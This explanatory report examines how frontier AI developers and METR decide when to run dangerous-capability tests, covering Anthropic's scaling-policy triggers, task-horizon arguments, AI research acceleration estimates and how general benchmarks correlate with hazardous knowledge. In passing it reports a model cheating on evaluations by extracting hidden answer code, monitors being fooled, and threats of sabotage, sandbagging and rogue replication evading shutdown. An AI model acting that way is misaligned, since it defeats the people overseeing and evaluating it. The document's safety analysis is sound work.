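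A critic at the nonprofit SaferAI objected that the rewrite replaced measurable thresholds with descriptions the company could reinterpret later. Anthropic answered that tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or be triggered by abilities well short of the dangerous level, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The company's experience with the two-to-eight-hour line supports that answer. But the critic had identified a real drawback, which became clear as the models got closer to the thresholds.

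### The two triggers in force in 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and kept the triggers from the 2024 rewrite. Before committing to a full assessment, Anthropic ran a preliminary one to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model it had fully assessed. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model did better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
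- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated.

If neither condition held, the policy required no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment.

Effective compute in this rule is a test score expressed as an amount of training computation. Suppose that in the Heron family every doubling of training computation has added two points to a combined score for coding and science, and a new version scores five points more than the last one assessed. That gain equals two and a half doublings, or about 5.7 times the effective compute, so the developer must run the full assessment even if it only doubled the computation and better algorithms produced the rest of the gain. A gain of three points would equal 2.8 times the effective compute, and the new version would be exempt.

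Anthropic planned to track this number during pre-training, using a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its thresholds. It called the method an open research question. It included the calendar condition because it had no comparable metric for improvements made after pre-training, such as better prompting or tools.

A developer whose effective compute grew in line with the trend would have met both conditions at about the same time. In another footnote, Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024 training computation grew 4.2-fold a year and algorithms improved 2.8-fold, with a further factor of about three from post-training. Computation and algorithms together multiply effective compute by about 12 a year, so it quadruples in between six and seven months. With the post-training factor, it quadruples in under five months. The fourfold rule therefore mattered most for a model that jumped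 ahead of the trend, and the six-month rule mattered most for one that Anthropic kept improving after training.

On a strict reading, the six-month rule allowed a full assessment to start more than six months after the previous one, because Anthropic promised to run the preliminary assessment "routinely" without saying how often. But Anthropic's staff and its critics seem to have agreed that the company meant six months at most.

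The full assessment required Anthropic to map the likely routes to harm and test a version of the model without safety training, using the tools and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could afford. Anthropic also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing. It aimed to finish within about a month of the trigger. If it couldn't show that the model was far enough below a capability threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

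### What the two-to-eight-hour checkpoint was for

The checkpoint was a separate rule attached to the capability thresholds for AI research. A model would reach the lower of these, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Testing for that directly is hard, so the company accepted the simpler argument that a model that can't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours can't do the researcher's whole job, which includes much longer projects.

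Passing the checkpoint did not show that a model had reached the full threshold, although failing was good evidence that it hadn't. By the time a model passed, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its stronger security standard, ASL-3, which is meant to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic also had to publish an update on its progress and begin testing for the full threshold and "any additional risks".

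The policy named autonomous replication as one of those further risks. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had no task-length stage and depended only on the preliminary and full assessments. Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyberattacks, but committed to consult experts and run tests before or after release. So the best-known use of task length as a trigger screened for autonomy, the domain closest to the tasks themselves, and it offers little evidence about whether task length would work for biology.

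Version 2.2 didn't specify the success rate for the checkpoint or how many tasks made up a "wide range". On METR's scale, at 50% success, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in late 2025, in the middle of the band. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, above the band. A company using METR's measure would have had only a few months between a model that partly met the checkpoint and one that clearly exceeded it.

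### When the simple argument ran out

By the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic was trying to rule out the full AI R&D-4 threshold and finding it difficult. In a thread reproduced in *wunan's shortform*, Hjalmar Wijk of METR pointed out that, according to the model's system card (the safety document published with a release), all of Anthropic's tests for AI research were close to saturation, leaving little room to measure further progress. In a survey also described in the card, heavy users inside the company estimated that AI sped them up by a median of two times and a mean of more than three.

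Wijk suspected that those self-reports were inflated and that the models' task horizons were still limited. But he complained that the card contained very little evidence that could rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI research in the near future.

Anthropic conceded much of this on 10 February 2026. It said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that ruling the threshold out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It had already adopted a fallback when it launched Opus 4.5. It would write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. These reports cover the danger that the model might secretly work against the company. Anthropic published the one for Opus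 4.6 on the day of its announcement.

The fallback is also a kind of screening trigger, because Anthropic decided which models got the extra analysis by comparing their overall capability with that of Opus 4.5. But that analysis no longer had to prove that a model could not automate research. It could rest on whether the model was likely to misuse the ability and whether the company would notice. For AI research, the screen had stopped saving work about two and a half years after Anthropic first wrote the two-to-eight-hour range into its policy.

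### Version 3 puts the analysis on a schedule

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, which has no preliminary assessment, fourfold rule or checkpoint. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and any internal models that could pose significant additional risks, and includes evaluation results for each model. Anthropic may analyse similar models together.

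A low score therefore no longer permanently exempts a weaker model from scrutiny. But Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report for each release, so the model can still reach customers before anyone has written a new analysis of it.

Under version 3.0, if Anthropic publicly deployed a model that it judged "significantly more capable" than any in the latest Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the new model changed the analysis, without waiting for the next report. For an internal model that came within the report's scope, it had 30 days to publish the discussion. "Significantly more capable" resembles the old "notably more capable", but has no number attached. Under the old rule, an outsider could at least ask whether a model was above or below four times the effective compute. Now Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and it must then publish an analysis but doesn't have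 to run a fixed set of tests.

Anthropic refined this rule in May 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks the company has already analysed in public, including in a system card. Suppose "significant" means five points on some index, and the last Risk Report covered a model scoring 60. A release scoring 66 needs an analysis. If the next release scores 70, version 3.0 would require another, because 70 is ten points above the model in the report. Version 3.4 would not, because 70 is only four points above the model already analysed at 66. This avoids repetitive paperwork but makes the quality of the analysis at 66 more important.

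Anthropic's main argument for the rewrite was that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The company therefore separated what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. It also said that it couldn't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a risk threshold. The argument about competition doesn't require giving up numerical triggers for testing, because a company can test its own models thoroughly whatever its rivals do. The difficulty of specifying evaluations is directly relevant to those triggers, and the trouble over Opus 4.5 and 4.6 makes that argument credible.

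Early results under the new system were mixed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of the first Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR objected to a staff survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

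The new policy also left a gap in cyber risk, which was still missing from the core threat models in the August report. The blogger Mowshowitz found this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He understood the argument that a cyberattack may not be catastrophic enough by itself, but thought the company had to deal with the risk in practice.

### Measuring the pace of progress

Version 3 has a single capability threshold for automated research, and a model's score on a set of tasks no longer has a defined role in it. Version 3.4 sets out two ways to reach the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. The second is the doubling of overall AI progress that Cotra summarised, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

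Anthropic had to explain several times what "doubling" meant. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling the productivity of researchers, so in April the company specified in version 3.1 that it meant the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. In version 3.4, it added that a case does not count if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

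Gains multiply over time, so doubling the pace of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, computation triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 81-fold. Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without much AI help, and with the fastest pace it has seen over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly.

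Anthropic measures the pace with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score for each model. The research group Epoch AI produces the original. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, couldn't get a clear account of how the two differ, but his best guess was that Anthropic's version has more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics affects Epoch's more. For example, if the best models' scores used to rise by 10 points a year and now rise by 19, the pace is 1.9 times what it was.

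In 2025 the policy used a general measure to help determine which models to test, but now the rate at which a general measure rises is part of the evidence for whether the capability threshold has been reached. The rate describes a company's progress over many months, so the company can't use it to decide which of two new models needs closer examination. An acceleration also has to continue for some time before the company can distinguish it from noise.

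In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which covered February to July. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Publicly, Anthropic put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

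### What METR found in October 2026

METR had read the private version as part of its investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

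METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result depends heavily on the choice of analysis.

| Measurement | Pace compared with the earlier period | Reported by |
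|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Bot Mutiny |
| Range across other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private August report | 1.97 times | Brinsa |

The 1.4 figure is the hardest to reconcile with the headline result. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The true acceleration is smaller than 1.9 if the first explanation is right, while the second would be a reason to prefer Anthropic's own trend.

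METR's baseline also differs from the policy's. If Anthropic's fastest stretch before October 2025 was quicker than its average, the ratio that matters for the threshold is lower. If AI was already helping substantially in 2025, the baseline is too fast and the ratio should be higher. An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't establish whether the ratio is above or below two, so the decision must rest partly on other evidence.

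METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The public has to rely on METR's judgement for that attribution, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one.

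The finding also implies a very large effect on researchers. Cotra assumes that the pace of algorithmic progress depends equally on research labour, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$:

$$\text{pace of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

In Anthropic's ninefold example, if computation keeps growing threefold a year, algorithms must improve 27-fold to reach 81-fold. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. With the same computing power for experiments, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times as much at the start, and perhaps ten times by now, because each new improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

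The same arithmetic shows why the clarification in version 3.1 mattered. Doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithmic progress only 1.4 times as fast, and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Even a fourfold productivity gain would make overall progress just 1.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a true fourfold gain very unlikely for an earlier Anthropic model, Mythos. So either the benefit from AI grew very quickly after Mythos, or the doubling owes more to other causes, or the index overstates it. METR's estimates are consistent with all three explanations.

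Cotra, who did not take part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's formal position is more cautious. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. According to Brinsa, METR also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Several reports left out a qualification. AP (2026), for example, summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks.

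The number is likely to rise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In early November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Cotra, version 3.4 was still its latest policy then. Under that version, the company decides when it has crossed the threshold. Once it does, any Risk Report that covers such a model and has significant redactions must go to at least one outside reviewer, who sees nearly all of the redacted material and publishes an assessment.

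## When does a low general score justify skipping a dangerous capability test?

Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint relied on the prerequisite argument that a model that can't do a task can't do a dangerous activity that includes it. In this case, the tasks were a set of software tasks and the activity was a researcher's whole job. Other decisions to skip a test rely only on a correlation argument, that models weak at the task have usually been weak at the dangerous activity.

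Heron Mini, the invented small model with a 40-minute horizon on software tasks, usually fails at two-hour tasks, so it is very unlikely to run a criminal business for a month without help. But it could still know a lot of virology. To skip the virology test, the developer has to assume that Heron Mini is like earlier small models, most of which knew little about the subject.

### What each argument assumes

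A prerequisite argument has four premises:

- Every realistic way of doing B includes A.
- The model has to do A itself, because no person or other tool can do it instead.
- The model really can't do A, and didn't just fail a badly run test.
- It will still be unable to do A until somebody tests it again.

If all four hold, the developer needs no record of earlier models, so the argument works even for a new kind of system. But any of them can fail. For example, experts might assume that a model must earn money before it can get its own computing power, when it could instead break into other people's servers or have a criminal pay for it.

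Inability is also usually a matter of degree. If B contains A, the chance of completing B is at most the chance of completing A, so a model that manages A once in a hundred attempts manages B no more often than that. If failures cost nothing and successes are easy to recognise, though, an attacker can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of completing A at least once is 63%:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

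This problem is serious when the task is to search for software flaws, but much smaller when the first mistake would expose the attacker.

The correlation argument holds only if the new model resembles earlier ones and someone has tested enough of those thoroughly. Suppose a developer fully tested 20 low-scoring models and found none of them dangerous. Even if as many as 14% of such models were dangerous, the developer would have about a 5% chance of finding none among 20, since $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. And a model trained on far more virology than its predecessors may not be comparable to those 20.

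A prerequisite argument is only as good as the experts' account of how the harm would happen. The correlation argument has the advantage of depending less on that account, because it rests on a long record of harmless models.

### METR's standard for showing inability

In its template for smaller developers, METR accepts a failed task as strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if two conditions hold. First, an AI that couldn't do the task would very likely lack that ability. Second, the model must keep failing the task even after elicitation as serious as an attacker's. This could include fine-tuning the model to attempt harmful tasks, running several copies as a team, and connecting it to whatever tools help most.

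In METR's example protocol for testing autonomy, testers improve the model's prompts, tools and training on practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks. For each test task, they allow a computing budget of at least twice the cost of the human labour. Someone reads the transcripts of failed runs to check that the task or the equipment wasn't at fault. The elicitation is adequate if another team couldn't quickly and predictably get better results. If the confidence interval for the score still includes the danger limit, the testers either repeat the tasks or treat the model as above the limit.

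METR wanted a small team to be able to do this in about a month for a few million dollars. No quick benchmark run meets that standard, but one can still support a prerequisite argument if the model is so far below the required level that no plausible elicitation would close the gap. For example, if better tools and fine-tuning could at most triple a model's time horizon, a model measured at 20 minutes would reach only an hour, well short of an eight-hour prerequisite.

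The protocol includes one such limit, which METR called very conservative. If a model's horizon was under an hour, METR thought using it, releasing it or scaling it up fourfold was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. The limit applies only to harm that an AI system could carry out from start to finish without people being the bottleneck.

A low horizon can also hide an ability to complete very long tasks, which is the ability that matters most. The protocol computes the horizon by adding up success rates at seven levels of task length, from a few minutes to about a month. In one of METR's illustrations, a model does well on tasks of up to 16 hours, fails everything longer, and gets a horizon of 8.2 hours. Another model is unreliable at most lengths but completes 30% of week-long tasks and 20% of month-long ones, and its horizon is only 2.8 hours. A developer using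 a four-hour cut-off would fully test the first model and skip the second, even though only the second can complete any month-long tasks. A developer making a prerequisite argument should therefore look at results on the long tasks as well as the horizon.

### How METR reasoned from task horizon to risk

METR made its most explicit prerequisite arguments in two 2025 reports on OpenAI models. Both reports covered the danger of AI making AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise causing a rapid intelligence explosion. They also covered the danger of AI replicating autonomously, including by evading shutdown, which METR calls rogue replication.

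METR concluded that further incremental development beyond GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, was very unlikely to produce either danger. It defined "incremental" as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. This was somewhat circular, because the definition limited how capable the future models could be, and METR then concluded that they couldn't do much harm. In its November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR acknowledged the problem and used a fixed period of six months instead.

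METR measured that model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. But a company can use a dangerous model internally before releasing it, so METR also needed an upper bound on the horizon of models OpenAI might build next. It randomly resampled its data many times, estimated a horizon and growth rate from each resample, and projected them all forward. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR thought most other ways of extrapolating would give less than 20 hours, and used 20 hours as its upper bound.

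METR then compared a model with a 20-hour time horizon against the two dangers. Such a model would still fail more than half the time at tasks that take an expert longer than 20 hours, such as writing an efficient solver for a complicated variant of tic-tac-toe. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks about a quarter as long, or five hours. METR expected even less in practice, because models that solved hour-long coding problems were also making disastrous errors when they stocked a vending machine. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. METR therefore treated the benchmark result as a rough upper limit on real-world ability.

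The conclusion also relied on assurances from OpenAI, which METR did not verify:

- OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would encourage it to hide information or mislead testers.
- It had no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to underperform deliberately or tamper with tests.
- It had no evidence that contradicted METR's results, and had shared any elicitation methods known to improve performance drastically.
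- The model had no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety or security work at the company.
- METR's assumptions behind the 20-hour bound were reasonable.

METR found no signs of deliberate underperformance in the model's written reasoning, but it considered this weak evidence. Its forecast excluded major algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power.

The safety margin was smaller than it first appears. When METR removed seven faulty tasks and counted successful cheating as real success, the estimated horizon rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper bound of 17.4 hours. METR still considered that far from concerning. But it meant that OpenAI's existing model could already have a horizon of 17.4 hours, when the 20-hour figure was meant to cover six more months of progress. By February 2026, two months ahead of METR's forecast date, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6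 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. That was close to the forecast's worst case, although METR had made the forecast for OpenAI's models.

### The 2026 reports rely on other evidence

By June 2026, METR could no longer argue this way for the strongest models. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on its ability, and couldn't find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. The results also fitted the existing trend, and some limited information from Anthropic supported that reading.

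OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated more often than any public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same standard tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

| How METR counted cheating | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 |
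|---|---|---|
| As failure, the standard method | 2 hours 42 minutes | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| As success | 3 hours 50 minutes | More than 270 hours |
| Left out | Not reported | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |

Counting cheating as success made the earlier model's horizon about 1.4 times as long and Sol's at least 24 times as long. METR considered none of the three figures for Sol robust. It based its conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. Since METR had no task that Sol clearly couldn't do, its argument relied mostly on correlation. The conclusion may well have been right, but the same reasoning could fail for a model that departed from the trend.

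METR relied even more on the developer in September, when its preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member (METR, 2026). Later that month, METR found that Claude Mythos 5.2 performed substantially better than another recent Anthropic model on tasks with checkable answers. It was uncertain whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely (METR, 2026).

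The remaining weakness seems to be judgement. In METR's November update, models tried to design new AI evaluations, but METR staff found none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Running a research programme plausibly requires good research judgement, but testing for it would be an expensive first measure if experts have to score every answer.

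### AI research, replication and sabotage

A low score is good evidence that a model can't fully automate AI research, but weaker evidence that it can't greatly speed that research up, since people can do the parts the model can't. This was one of METR's objections to Anthropic's first Risk Report. METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own evaluations and partly because there were no public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

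METR's tenfold threshold was meant to connect acceleration to automation. A person who still checks all of an AI's code can't work ten times as fast if checking takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken. METR concluded that a tenfold speed-up would probably need near-complete automation of engineering, with little oversight. A year later, Cotra estimated that AI was giving Anthropic the equivalent of perhaps ten times as much research labour. METR's six-month forecast for OpenAI could still have been correct, but the argument behind it would not have held for much longer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that at some point in 2027 a company would probably rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. If so, even the argument against full automation will soon stop holding for frontier models.

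To replicate autonomously, a model has to do nearly everything itself, often while people try to stop it. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026, examined a related danger: agents inside an AI company that start running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), internal agents could plausibly start a minimal operation of this kind, but they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. They could already complete some software projects that take people days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves. A long task horizon on ordinary software problems therefore no longer shows how close a model is to surviving on its own, although a very short one is still reassuring.

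Sabotage is harder to rule out because a single harmful act can be short. A model might need only a few minutes to insert a subtle error into a safety test. METR covered sabotage inside AI companies in its GPT-5 assessment but mostly left it out for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, because deciding which kinds of sabotage to include had become increasingly hard.

A different prerequisite argument applies to complicated sabotage. METR found that leading models still needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have a good chance of detecting a plan. But a METR researcher who took the place of an AI inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. The argument therefore depends on whether a model can plan without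 leaving a trace, which neither a benchmark average nor a task horizon measures.

### Cyberattack: working alone or with a skilled person

A model carrying out a cyberattack unattended must find a way in, move through the network, avoid detection and recover when something goes wrong. METR's autonomy protocol estimates that finding a network's weakness, writing a self-spreading program and taking control of the machines takes 64 to 256 hours of human work. A model that fails most day-long tasks is unlikely to manage this against a well-defended target. Those failures are less reassuring if the attacker can try thousands of poorly defended targets and needs to succeed against only a few.

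The argument mostly fails when the model is helping a skilled person. Heron has about a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour job alone, but about an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task. An experienced attacker could split the job into sixteen half-hour pieces, let Heron try each one, and expect to redo about three. The attacker also supplies the strategy and stealth that the model lacks. Some useful pieces are already short. For example, METR's protocol lists building a phishing site, with a plausible address, login page and email, among tasks of one to four hours.

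A low rating for AI research doesn't imply a low rating for cyber. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol concerned automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol and its two sister models, including the lower-cost Terra, as "High" capability for both cyber and biological and chemical risks, but none of them reaches that level for AI self-improvement.

### Biology: advice can be enough

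In biology, a person can carry out the long task themselves. They might spend months in a laboratory and ask a model for help only when an experiment fails. The model could answer each question in under a minute, without having to plan the project, operate equipment or remember earlier work. Its answer could still determine whether the project succeeds if it replaces knowledge that would otherwise take the person years of training to acquire.

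METR's template defines the biological danger as help to non-experts, or to experts who want to make something worse. METR also warns that its autonomy protocol would not catch a model whose advice greatly increased the number of people who could create an engineered pandemic. For the same reason, METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission to the US government, treats weapons development and long-horizon autonomy as capabilities to measure separately.

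For example, METR used GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of under three hours to argue that its autonomy risk was low, but OpenAI treated the same model as High capability in biology and released it with the corresponding safeguards. Treating the model this way doesn't prove that it could help someone make a weapon, but the short horizon would not have been a good reason to skip biology testing.

Some biological dangers have demanding prerequisites. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It does not treat the model as able to help with novel ones, because the model still has weaknesses that limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. An AI that ran a whole biological project itself, including hiring people for the laboratory work, would again need long-term planning.

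A model probably can't give good ordinary advice on biology unless it can answer technical questions correctly, so a very low score on general science questions is more relevant than a short task horizon. Once a model can answer those questions, the developer has to test its biological capabilities directly.

How much a low general score can rule out depends mainly on how much of the work the model must do itself. The ratings below assume that the model falls far short of the prerequisite even after serious elicitation.

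| Danger | What the model itself must do | What weakens the argument | Strength of the prerequisite argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Get resources and keep running while people try to stop it | An easier route, such as stolen computing power, or help from a person | Strong |
| Full automation of AI research | Complete projects lasting weeks and choose what to study | Tests too easy to find the model's limits | Strong |
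| Large acceleration of AI research | Do most of the engineering with little checking | People can do the remaining work | Moderate |
| Sabotage inside an AI company | Make a harmful change without anyone noticing | One short act may be enough | Weak for single acts, moderate for long campaigns |
| Unattended cyberattack | Break in, stay hidden and recover from errors | Cheap repeated attempts on weak targets | Moderate to strong |
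| Cyber help for a skilled person | Complete one useful piece of an attack | The person supplies the other pieces | Weak |
| Biological advice to a person | Answer technical questions correctly | The person does the long laboratory work | Very weak from task horizon, moderate from failure on basic science questions |

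## How closely do general scores track biological, cyber and AI research ability?

A developer that skips virology tests because a model has weak general ability is relying on a correlation between the two. Researchers have measured several correlations of this kind. Across models released years apart, general scores track almost everything, including knowledge that would help an attacker. The correlation looks much weaker among models released within the same few months, and nobody seems to have published a figure for the most realistic biology tests.

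### One factor behind most benchmark scores

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The median correlation was 0.73. Correlations were a little higher between benchmarks from the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than between benchmarks from different categories (0.68).

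Epoch AI uses this agreement to justify combining benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, which Anthropic adapted to measure its own pace of progress. Individual benchmarks have a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the index, ranging from 0.46 to 0.96. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the index includes each benchmark.

Principal component analysis gives another measure of how much one factor explains. It finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, then calculates what share of all the variation in the data that sum accounts for. If there are $K$ benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation $r$, the share is

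$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

Four completely unrelated benchmarks would still give 25%, so a share means little without the number of benchmarks behind it.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component captured 90% of the variance in five well-known tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found that it captured 71% in twelve tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used newer and more varied benchmarks, including tests of computer use and video, and found that it captured about half. Krakauer also cites a much larger study by Ilić and Gignac.

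| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained by one factor | Average correlation this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 26 | 12 | 71% | 0.68 |
| Ilić and Gignac, cited by Krakauer | 591 | 12 | 66% | about 0.63 |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 onwards, out of 39 | about 50% | about 0.5 |

One factor therefore explains less when the tests are more varied. Half is still a lot for a single number, and is similar to the 40–60% that Krakauer gives for human intelligence tests. However, *ADELE technical blog* contrasts Ilić's single factor with the three that a 2023 study found (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). It attributes such conflicts partly to tests that don't cover the full range of abilities.

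Epoch AI also found a second component, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness". This pattern fits Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents, and it suggests that a developer can improve some abilities more than others by choosing what to work on.

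Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why abilities rise together, which would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a model can't get much better at virology without getting better at everything. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and rise together only because customers want them all and developers pay for them all. A general score would be a safe guide for screening if the deep explanation is right, but if the contingent one is right, it works only as long as developers keep spreading their effort in the usual way. Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent explanation.

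### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Ren and colleagues published what seem to be the only coefficients that directly link a general score to hazard-related tests. To find out which safety benchmarks merely measure general ability, they computed a general score for each of 26 chat models from the twelve tests and compared it with the model's score on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

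Ren and colleagues found that models' general ability correlated with their safety scores at −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cyber. The correlations are negative because more hazardous knowledge counted as a lower safety score, so models with more general ability usually had more hazardous knowledge. For comparison, they note that math scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

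Training computation predicted hazardous knowledge just as well as the general score did, with absolute correlations of 0.91, 0.83 and 0.86 across the 21 models with computation estimates. So in this sample, a developer who knew the size of the training run would have learned little more about hazardous knowledge by running twelve benchmarks.

These results are strong, but they cover an easy case because the models differed so much in size. They ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which had the lowest general score among those listed, to Mixtral 8x22B, which is hundreds of times larger. Almost any test would rank Mixtral above that Qwen model. The general score also overlaps in content with the hazard test, since it includes medical exam questions and MMLU, which has sections on virology and computer security.

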